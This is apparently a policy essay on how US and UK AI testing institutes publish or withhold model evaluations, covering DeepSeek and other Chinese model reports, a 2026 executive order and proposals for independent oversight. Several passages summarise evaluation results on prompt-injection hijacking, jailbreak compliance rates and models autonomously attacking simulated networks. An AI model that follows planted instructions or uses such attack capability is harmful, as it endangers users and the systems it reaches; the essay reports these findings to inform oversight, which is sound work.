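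A ministry needs no agreement to control what an institute publishes, because the testers work for it. In 1953 the Commerce Department controlled the release of the National Bureau of Standards' report on battery additives, and it has the same authority over the bureau's successor, NIST, today. Neither the American nor the British government seems to have published a rule on who must approve an institute's report, how long approval may take or what the testers can do if somebody refuses. The UK institute's 2024 policy lists the kinds of information the institute will withhold but does not name the person who decides.

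Security agencies can classify a result, after which anyone who reveals it risks prosecution. Freedom of information laws offer little help, since they exempt both national security secrets and confidential business information. If an institute uses classified knowledge about weapons to test models, its results may be secret from the start.

### The DeepSeek evaluations

The US institute's best-known reports are on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In September 2025 the institute, then called CAISI, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). It found that DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model, and one American model matched DeepSeek's best at 35% lower cost on average.

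The largest differences were in security. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were about 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The administration had ordered CAISI's comparison of American AI with DeepSeek, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates DeepSeek Lags*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited the president's AI Action Plan for a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI" and said that American AI dominated. His statement doesn't make the measurements wrong, but it gave readers reason to wonder whether he would have released a report with the opposite result.

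In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford accused NIST of turning open science into a security scare. He pointed out that the report contained no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or stolen data. This is a fair objection to the talk of an "adversary", particularly as Lutnick had told the institute to look for backdoors. It is a weaker objection to the tests, because an agent that strangers can easily hijack is dangerous whatever its maker intended.

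The institute's method of comparing safeguards raises a more technical difficulty. In July 2026 it assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers but tested the American models' safeguards through their makers' services, with the companies' extra filters switched on. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) acknowledges that testing Z.ai's own service might have given different results. The comparison is fair for someone who downloads a model and runs it without filters, but much less informative for customers of Z.ai's service.

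### The second DeepSeek report

The institute's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, used a more careful method. It included nine benchmarks in five subject areas, two of which were not public, so developers could not easily have trained their models on the answers to those two. The table gives six of the nine results.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
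|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a sample) |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (not public) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | School competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |

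To combine the results, the institute adapted item response theory, a method from school testing. It treated each model as a student with ability θ and each task as an exam question with difficulty δ. The model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. The institute chose the abilities and difficulties that best fitted all the results, giving each subject area equal weight.

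On the resulting scale, an extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 Pro scored 800. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. In DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro had appeared to match models that were only two months old.

The size of the gap depends on the choice of tests. V4 Pro was almost level on well-known science and mathematics questions and far behind on hacking and on the two private benchmarks. A sceptic could suspect either side of choosing tests that suited it, but the institute had a good defence because it had committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it had set the model up properly. It reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks,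 which did not help the case for American products. Outsiders still can't repeat the private tests, so they have to trust the institute on the results that matter most to its conclusion.

### Has the institute assessed American models as publicly?

In late 2024 the US and UK institutes published joint tests of two American models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Since then, every model with its own report on NIST's list of the US institute's publications has been Chinese. The reports cover DeepSeek's models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K3, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

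American models appear in these reports for comparison. The GLM-5.2 assessment includes scores for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and for GPT-5.5, with the developers' outer filters switched off. On a test of models' ability to write working attacks on the software inside the Chrome browser, Mythos Preview scored 57% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. These results suggest that the model most dangerous as a hacking tool was American, but the institute's stated findings concern GLM-5.2, and it discusses the American models only to show how far ahead they are.

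A report six days later was less specific. UK AISI and CAISI had tested Kimi K3 in a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives an average of 17 steps for Kimi K3 and 28.5 for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", but does not name those models.

The imbalance has innocent explanations. An institute can test a downloadable model without accepting a developer's conditions, and American businesses may know less about Chinese models and need the information more. But readers who learn mainly about the dangers of one country's products will get a distorted picture of where the risks lie, even if every number is right.

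### The order of June 2026

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed as Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, gave officials 60 days to create a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring how well AI models can carry out or assist cyberattacks. Officials also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", which developers are asked to show the government before release. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models qualify.

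The order allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" and subjects the government's access to nondisclosure requirements, but it has no provision for informing the public. Hickok's *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) noted that officials need not give Congress an unclassified summary and that the Government Accountability Office has no role. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) criticised the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and apply it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes.

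On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told the US institute to pause its public reports while the administration put the order into effect. The order itself contains no such instruction. The institute could still test models for the government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the story and names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. The officials were worried that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Others in the administration thought the order was giving a new group work that the institute already did.

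The administration does not seem to have published the instruction, so its exact scope is unknown, but it did not stop all publication. CAISI (2026) released its GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July. The document is dated 8 July but quotes Z.ai's stock market value on 17 July, so somebody was still editing it on the day of its release. The Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 reports followed, and NIST published further guidance on methods, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), in November.

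The Associated Press's statement that the institute "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad, since reports on Chinese models resumed within six weeks. No report devoted to an American model has appeared since June, but the institute had not published one for well over a year before the halt either. Only the institute's staff and their superiors know whether the instruction blocked forthcoming reports on American models or had little effect on what the public would have seen.

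### What Congress asked

Senator Ted Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 26 June. He asked them to let the institute continue its work alongside the other agencies and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published". He sent copies to three cabinet secretaries, the White House chief of staff and the director of the NSA.

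Budd did not oppose the order. He praised the NSA's expertise and accepted that foreign governments might steal or sabotage American models. He argued for openness mainly on economic grounds, saying that published tests help other researchers and companies build better models and benchmarks. He also valued the DeepSeek reports because they warned businesses about unsafe Chinese products. The administration could satisfy much of his request by publishing only about Chinese models, which is roughly what happened.

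In his letter, Budd also read the order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with researchers and even with developers. The order is ambiguous on this point. The sentence that gives the director "such a determination" comes straight after the lines on both the threshold and the sharing, so it could refer to either or both.

By August, more members of Congress were asking about the missing reports, according to the Associated Press story on ABC News. They do not appear to have received a public answer. OTA's overseers in Congress routinely received its studies, so they could tell if one was late. Members who want a report from the US institute have to ask the executive branch for it, and they may not know which tests to ask about.

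### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary testing framework that the order required. It would not reveal what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

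Some details emerged after officials met technology companies the next day. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the plan would exempt some models that anyone can download. Yet the developers of such models had mostly been left out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A coalition of groups from the left and the right called for publication. By early September federal agencies also faced a lawsuit, which *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) links to fears that secrecy could conceal manipulation and corruption.

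The White House had not released the framework when CBS News asked about it on 10 September, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information on it. This is the hardest part of the secrecy to defend, because the framework sets out how companies and the government should deal with each other, and the government does not treat it as a national security secret. Three large companies have read a draft of the rules, while smaller competitors, legislators and the public have to guess what they contain.

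### The case for secrecy

The arguments for keeping some test results secret are serious. Even Hickok, who dislikes the order, accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect.

Publishing a result can also be dangerous. Models can now find unknown flaws in software that banks, hospitals and power companies use. Testers who described such a flaw before anyone had fixed it would help attackers. A detailed report on biological weapons might reveal which steps are hardest and how a model helped someone past them. Scores alone could help a foreign spy service decide which company's model to steal.

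Secrecy also gives testers access to more knowledge. The NSA breaks into foreign computer systems, so its staff can judge whether a model's technique is new or merely clever, but they could not share that knowledge with an institute that published everything. The preference for a secret process is not limited to the Trump administration. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, supported giving the NSA the lead on the security implications of frontier models.

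Officials sometimes can't explain why a fact is sensitive without revealing it, which is the hardest problem for anyone who wants an outside check. Several details that are harmless on their own may also be harmful together, and neither a tester who sees only her own results nor a senator is well placed to judge when that is the case.

There is even a security argument for treating Chinese and American models differently. Nobody can recall an open Chinese model once thousands of people have downloaded it, so a public warning may be the only remedy. If a closed American model has a flaw, the government can ask the developer to fix it and withhold the finding until that is done.

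All this supports withholding technical details and delaying some results, but not indefinite silence about how American models performed. A flaw is much less dangerous once it is repaired, and an attacker learns very little from a sentence such as "the model completed the attack in seven of ten attempts." The halt in June was a reasonable precaution if officials needed a few weeks to write rules for the new process. They announced in August that the framework was finished, but have not explained publicly why reports on American models should wait any longer.

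### Britain's publication record

UK AISI regularly names American companies in its publications. On 13 April 2026, it released an evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities. Less than two months later, American officials cited fears about Mythos-type models as a reason to stay silent. In August, UK AISI reported its own testing accident. On 1 December, it published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in Zero Energy, the hardest of its simulated company networks.

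Both models took over the network without human help in every run they completed. The institute reported a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and described the conditions that had made the task easier. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error had given the models more access at the start than the testers intended. Readers could use these details to judge how far the result would apply to a real company.

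Anyone can read this finding on a British website, so American officials could not have kept it from attackers by stopping their own institute from publishing it. This weakens the argument for withholding findings about models that both countries have tested, but not the argument for protecting what American agencies learn from classified tests.

The December report was only a mild test of British independence, because OpenAI had already given both models its own "Critical" rating for cyber risk and the institute's results supported that rating. A report that contradicted a developer's reassurances just before a launch would be stronger evidence of independence. British ministers also had no obvious reason to object, since the companies are American and the institute's work brings Britain attention. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports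 that, after the Mythos evaluation, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said many other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute. Nobody knows how a minister would treat a finding that embarrassed a British company or the government's own use of AI.

The UK institute withholds some results. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute published what it called its first public analysis of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking. It put the gap at four to seven months and mentioned that earlier "internal evaluations" of models released between January and September 2025 had found a gap of six to ten months. The public learned of the earlier estimate only when the institute had a newer one. The institute may have had a good reason to wait, but it did not give one.

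It is also unclear who makes these decisions. The institute's directors presumably approve most reports, perhaps after consulting the developer and the security services. Because they are civil servants, they would have to obey a minister who told them not to publish, and no known rule would require the minister or the directors to disclose the instruction. Britain's better record therefore comes from the habits of its present officials, which a new minister could quickly change.

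### What a right to publish would have to contain

A workable law would start by requiring institutes to publish completed tests by default. Permission to publish, like OTA's, would help an institute's director less, because the director has less job security than OTA's did and might prefer not to use it. With a duty to publish, the director could say that the law required it.

Security agencies would need a fixed period in which to object. The Pentagon held up OTA's missile defence study for eight months because nothing required it to finish sooner. Software researchers often give a company 90 days to repair a flaw before they describe it in public. An institute could use a similar period for technical details and a shorter one, perhaps 30 days after a model's release, for its main conclusions. If the agencies missed the deadline, the institute would publish the report. If they objected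 in time, they would have to identify the passages and choose from a short list of grounds, such as an unrepaired flaw or practical help with a weapon. They could not object on grounds of embarrassment, trade policy or a company's share price.

The developer should see a draft too, so that it can correct errors and point out trade secrets, but it should not have a veto. This rule would be hard to introduce while access is voluntary, because a company could turn to a more discreet tester. That would be less likely if the British and American institutes adopted the same terms, since a developer would have trouble avoiding both.

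Whenever the institute withheld something, it would publish a short notice giving the model, the general subject of the test, the office that objected, the reason for the objection and the date on which that office must reconsider. OTA voluntarily did something similar when it printed the tables of contents of its missing chapters. If even the notice would be dangerous, a few legislators with security clearance could receive the full report and check that the objection was genuine. They would not be ideal judges, but they would at least include members of the opposition.

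The law should also require a public list of completed evaluations. A rule about reports doesn't cover tests that never lead to one, and the US institute has carried out dozens of those. The list could leave out unreleased models until their launch. It would reveal no methods and cost almost nothing to keep, and it would show whether the institute was testing American models as often as Chinese ones but publishing only the Chinese results.

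## Which safeguards do the institutes have, and would the missing ones help?

The history of technology assessment suggests nine safeguards, including a right to publish. The US and UK institutes have none of them in full. The EU AI Office does better, mainly because of the AI Act, but OTA had more than any of them. In the table, South Korea's institute, which is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, represents those inside a research body.

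| Safeguard | OTA | US institute | UK institute | EU AI Office | South Korea's institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Founding statute | Present: 1972 Act | Absent: bills pending | Absent: no bill introduced | Present: the AI Act sets its duties | Partial: the minister "may" operate it |
| 2. Governance shared between parties | Present: six members from each | Absent: answers to the Commerce Secretary | Absent: answers to ministers | Partial: commissioners from several parties, but no board of its own | Absent: only the host's board |
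| 3. Head with a fixed term | Partial: six years, but removable without a reason | Absent: no term, and only an acting director | Absent: no known term | Absent: an official whom the Commission can move | Unknown: the host appoints |
| 4. Several possible commissioners | Partial: mostly committee chairmen | Absent: one administration sets the tasks | Absent: ministers and its own directors | Partial: a scientific panel can send it warnings | Partial: ministry and host |
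| 5. Secure money | Absent: yearly vote | Absent: yearly ceiling, no minimum | Partial: four-year plan that ministers can change | Partial: seven-year EU spending limits | Unknown: depends on the host's budget |
| 6. Right to publish | Partial: permission, but no duty | Absent: superiors can stop a report | Absent: publishes by habit | Unknown: testing powers began in August 2026 | Unknown: depends on the host's rules |
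| 7. Legal access to information | Present: could demand departments' data | Absent: voluntary agreements | Absent: voluntary agreements | Partial: only for models on the EU market | Unknown: no reported power over companies |
| 8. Conflict-of-interest rules with balanced review | Present: both, for full studies | Partial: civil service rules, no balanced panel | Partial: civil service rules, no balanced panel | Partial: outside testers must be independent of AI providers | Unknown: depends on the host's rules |
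| 9. Users who will defend it | Partial: many, but few with power over its money | Partial: members of both parties, and OpenAI | Partial: both main parties, so far untested | Unknown: no public test yet | Unknown: no public test yet |

Some of these marks are debatable. OTA's right to information could count as partial because it did not override military secrecy, and so could the AI Office's statute, because the Office does not exist apart from the Commission. Neither change would alter the ranking. The safeguards also differ in value, and legal access matters most to a body that tests companies' products.

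Six entries in South Korea's column are unknown, so it's hard to tell whether a research host protects an AI institute as well as it seems to have protected some older bodies.

The table covers the institutes' written rules, not how they behave. The American and British institutes differ in only one row, so written safeguards can't explain why the UK institute published more about American models in 2026 than the American one did. Safeguards matter most when somebody powerful wants to suppress a finding, and there is no public sign that a minister has yet tried to do this at the UK institute.

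### Does testing need too much secrecy and speed?

If the institutes copied OTA's whole procedure, which took a year or two, they would report long after each launch.

Most of the safeguards would not slow a test, however. A statute, a fixed term for the director and a longer budget period would not take up testers' time or disclose anything about a model. A governing board would cause delays if it had to approve every test, but it could approve a yearly programme, as the Flemish institute's board did, and leave the individual tests to the staff.

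Balanced review is harder to add because no developer would want its competitors or critics to examine a model before launch. A mixed panel could still check the methods in advance and the finished report afterwards, although any corrections to the report would come too late for that launch and could only help with the next one.

Institutes do need some secrecy. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) warn that a body with early access to every leading company's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser. All three writers recommend setting levels of disclosure before testing begins: unclassified ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of what a model can do. They fear that if nobody sets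 these limits early, officials will classify more and more.

If they are right, secrecy makes a publication rule more necessary. OTA also handled military secrets under a board of politicians from both parties. The objection is strong against OTA's open panels and long reviews, but weak against the other safeguards.

### Why copy a body that closed?

OTA had four of the nine safeguards in full and four in part, but it lacked the ninth, secure funding. Its opponents in Congress closed it by withholding funds.

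This explanation is a little too convenient, because it comes after the fact. Even with a five-year budget, OTA would have faced a hostile Speaker, and Congress could have repealed the law that funded it. A longer budget might have kept the office open through the months when closing it was most useful as a symbol, but it couldn't have guaranteed the office's survival after that.

Another problem with the objection is that safeguards can be useful even if they don't keep a body open. OTA's safeguards helped it stand by its conclusions on missile defence for years before it closed.

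Shared governance may have contributed to OTA's closure by encouraging the neutrality that left the office with few determined allies. Germany's TAB is also neutral, yet it has kept every party's support, probably because every party group can ask it for a study. If so, shared governance works best when many politicians can also commission studies. Two cases can't prove this, but a government that gave its AI institute a bipartisan board would be wise to also let both sides propose tests.

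### Would ministers ignore a protected institute?

Ministers listen to people they trust, and they may stop consulting a director they can't dismiss. If nobody consults the institute, it is not much use, however honest its advice is.

The Government Accountability Office is better protected than any AI institute. In most recent years, it has reported that departments carried out at least 70% of the recommendations it had made four years earlier. The agency compiles this figure itself, and many of the recommendations concern routine administration, which is much less contentious than the launch of an AI model.

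Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which forecasts the public finances, has had legal independence since 2011. In September 2022 the chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced large tax cuts without a forecast from the office. The government's borrowing costs jumped, and he lost his job three weeks later. Investors had several worries, including the missing forecast. In 2024 Parliament let the office publish a forecast on its own initiative if a government tried to announce major measures without one.

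A government can therefore ignore a protected body, but that may be harder when people outside government rely on the body's work. The AI institutes do not have this advantage yet, since few investors or customers wait for their results before acting.

Institutes with few safeguards can lack influence too. The US institute has almost none, yet its director had little part in the administration's largest decisions about models in 2026. The UK institute's directors have the prime minister's attention, and they could keep it if a law limited ministers' power to dismiss them. The risk of being ignored is a good argument against moving testers far from government, but not much of one against protecting them where they are.

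### Writing the institutes into law

Jay Obernolte's bill, which the House Science Committee approved in June, has advanced further than most of the American proposals. The text prepared for the vote, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would give the US institute a statutory basis. It would also require the institute to evaluate both American models and those from "foreign adversaries", so the institute could not legally evaluate only Chinese models. The bill would let it share information and exchange staff with similar bodies in friendly countries, which would give its work with the UK institute a firmer legal basis.

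The bill would do much less for publication. The director "may" publish an evaluation but would not have to. The choice would belong to the director, not the Commerce Secretary, but the Secretary would appoint the director and could apparently dismiss one over a decision the Secretary disliked. The institute would also need a company's consent to publish any information the company had provided, and a developer could argue that this included the results of tests on a model it had lent.

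Another clause would stop federal, state and local governments from using that information to regulate the company. This would encourage developers to cooperate, but if a test revealed a serious danger, a regulator might have to find the evidence again by other means.

Several other proposals would establish the institute too:

- The Future of AI Innovation Act, a Senate bill from February 2026, would have it develop voluntary standards with companies and federal agencies. The Office of Senator Todd Young (2026) presented the new version as a reflection of President Trump's AI Action Plan.
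- H.R. 8516, in Bill Sponsor's copy, would establish it "subject to the availability of appropriations", which openly leaves the money to later votes.
- Obernolte's broader draft with Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, as FedScoop reported. The Commerce Secretary would again appoint the director, according to Kelley.

Even the most generous of these would leave the institute dependent on yearly votes for its money. Congress also has little time left, because bills that have not passed by the end of this Congress, on 3 January 2027, will lapse. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September.

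Adding a fixed term for the director to Obernolte's bill would raise a constitutional problem. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not protect the single head of a powerful consumer finance regulator from dismissal by the president. The Court left an exception for lower-ranking officials who have limited duties and make no policy. The director of an institute that only tests models might qualify, provided Congress did not give the institute power over companies. But the Court has tended to favour presidents in such disputes, so the exception may be narrow.

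A president may also disobey the law. In January 2025 Trump removed more than a dozen inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside departments, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law required. A federal judge later ruled the removals unlawful but did not reinstate them. A fixed term would probably not save a director whom a president was determined to remove. But it would force the president to act openly and perhaps defend the decision in court, and having to do that might deter a lesser official such as a Commerce Secretary.

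British ministers have promised a law but not introduced one. The Office for Budget Responsibility would be a good model for it. The office works for the government, but the law gives it "complete discretion" over how it does so. The chancellor chooses its chair for a five-year term, and a House of Commons committee must agree to the appointment and to any dismissal. A similar law could give the UK institute a statutory basis and protect its head from dismissal by ministers alone. Parliament could also add a duty to publish.

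Such a law would not give the institute access to models unless it also placed duties on companies. It would also be easier to repeal than an American one, because a British government normally has a majority in the Commons. But ministers would need a public vote in Parliament to weaken the institute, which they can now do without one.

### Outside assessors

In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists published Mingyan Liu's proposal for the Defense Department to bring in outside assessors for the classified testing under Executive Order 14409. The assessors would be federally funded research and development centres, which universities or non-profit groups run mainly for a government department. The candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses.

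Liu's proposal is based on FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government approves cloud services. In FedRAMP, an outside organisation assesses the service, but federal officials decide whether to authorise it. Under the proposal, the research centres would assess the evaluation standards for frontier models, so the National Security Agency would no longer be the only judge of its own standards. Officials with security clearance would make the final decision.

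These centres fit the work well. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and Defense Department contracts, so the government would not have to build an assessor from nothing. Their agreements restrict outside work, and Liu argues that the centres therefore don't rely on developers' money and have no stake in which models the government classes as frontier. Liu accepts that an extra assessor would take time and money but thinks both are manageable.

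The proposal would reduce dependence on industry more than dependence on the government. A centre that depends on Defense Department contracts has a reason not to embarrass the department. TAB also works under contract, but its client is a parliament in which every party has a say, while these centres all work mainly for the executive. The centres' agreements can last up to five years before renewal, which gives them more security than the US institute has.

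Independence from the companies may also be incomplete. Carnegie Mellon, for example, employs Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board. He does not run the university's Software Engineering Institute, but a university with several ties to AI companies would need clear rules to keep those ties from influencing the assessments.

Liu also proposes that NIST publish criteria for "trusted partners", the organisations that get new models before everyone else. This would make one part of the secret process easier for outsiders to check. The test results would remain secret, though, and developers could still refuse to take part.

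Another of Obernolte's bills, the FRONTIER Act, would make some outside assessment compulsory. He introduced it in July with Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, and Trahan is a cosponsor. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would set national standards for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with requirements that vary by developer size. An auditor with a legal right of access would not depend on a company's goodwill. But if the company could choose and pay the auditor, it could look for a lenient one. The bill would also do little for the US institute if private auditors did the work.

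### An industry-funded standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for a new American body to test frontier models. His proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, would model the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private organisation that inspects its members, writes rules for them and can expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and keeps authority over the most important decisions, as the Cato Institute explains.

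Companies would at first volunteer their models to the AI body for review up to 30 days before release. Once the body's tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. The body would design its early tests with the companies and later write its own, which it would keep secret so that developers could not train models on them. It could also coordinate a slowdown in development if the danger became serious enough.

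According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis wants independent members to hold a majority on the watchdog's board and hoped it would open before the end of the year. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would probably pay most of the cost.

A contributor to Lawfare had suggested a FINRA for AI in April, and Google had adopted a version in June, but Hassabis's essay attracted unusually wide support. Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella among its supporters and reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, who generally opposes regulation of technology, preferred it to direct government control. Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, under which the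 SEC would supervise the body. The administration was still considering the plan in early September, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026) reports that Trump was backing industry self-regulation at the end of that month.

This design could fill two of the largest gaps in the American column of the table. Industry fees could pay for far more staff and computing than Congress has been willing to fund, and a compulsory stage would end developers' right to refuse a test. A private body would also be somewhat harder for a Commerce Secretary to rename or redirect.

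The drawback is greater dependence on the companies. FINRA's record gives some reason for concern. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused it of favouring the firms that pay for it over the investors it should protect. A former head of its enforcement division said that its fines were too low and that some large firms found them cheaper than obeying the rules. SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved FINRA's "restricted" label for high-risk brokers, but FINRA applied the label to none in its first year. SLCG works for law firms in disputes about investments, so it isn't a neutral critic, but it based its count on public records.

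The problem could be worse in AI because there are so few companies. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can usually offend one of them without risking much of its funding. If five AI developers shared the cost of a standards body equally, each would supply a fifth of its budget. A compulsory fee would prevent a company from withdrawing its money after a bad result, but the five could still act together to keep the fee low.

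Nguyen and colleagues compare the arrangement to credit rating agencies, which the issuers of bonds pay to rate those bonds. Public trust in the agencies collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis. They also doubt that a majority of public members on the board is enough, because those members' own interests can change over time. They would instead split the work into three parts with separate money:

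- Only neutral, non-industry money would pay for defining what counts as "safe" and "tested".
- Companies could pay for shared testing tools and computing.
- Research institutions and public-interest groups would carry out the evaluations. RAND, for example, could work with the Center for Democracy & Technology, which defends civil rights online.

They would also have a company sign one multi-year agreement covering both its payments and access to its models, including those it used only internally, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. This addresses dependence on industry better than anything in Hassabis's essay, though someone would still have to find neutral funding.

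Other weaknesses would remain. Hassabis wants companies to publish technical details of their models but does not say whether the body would publish its own results. The voluntary stage has no end date. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told Fortune that there must be "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory testing.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market group, has raised a constitutional objection to a FINRA-style regulator. Courts do limit the power private bodies can use. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body that could keep a model off the market would probably need similar review, which would return the final decision to a government agency.

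Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers a federal agency for AI like the one that regulates aviation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the agency could block a release from its first day. Such an agency would solve the problem of access without relying on industry's money. But an administration could also use that power against a company it disliked, so the agency would need much stronger protection from politics than the US institute has now.

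### A check from Congress

Congress could instead rebuild its own expertise and use it to examine the executive's findings. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes legislators who depend heavily on briefings from companies, outside groups and lobbyists. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in a year, and Google spent $16.5 million. OTA's last budget would be about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, thinks an equivalent body would cost closer to $100 million. He also thinks it would have to adapt to a Congress in which committees matter less than in the 1990s.

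A new OTA with the old rules would bring back a bipartisan board and reports that do not belong to the administration. It would help Congress question an institute's methods and study subjects that the institute neglects, such as bias or the effects of AI on work. It could not replace the testers, because the 1972 Act bars it from running laboratories and gives it no right to companies' information. It would also still need annual funding from Congress, which closed the original OTA.

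A larger unit in the Government Accountability Office would be easier to set up, because the agency already has a technology assessment team of more than 100 people. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls the team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for OTA. He doesn't expect congressional offices to attract the best AI specialists. The offices would not need them if their job was to check how others had chosen, run and reported tests.

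The agency's policy is to give requests from a committee's senior minority member the same priority as requests from the chair, so the opposition could ask for a review even if the majority had no interest in one. The main obstacle is secrecy. The agency has a right to departments' records, but a president can exempt records of foreign intelligence work. That exemption could protect much of the National Security Agency's testing from review.

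The US institute's unclassified work would be easier to examine. Congress could ask the auditors to examine it now, without a new statute. The auditors could begin by comparing the evaluations the institute has completed with those it has published.
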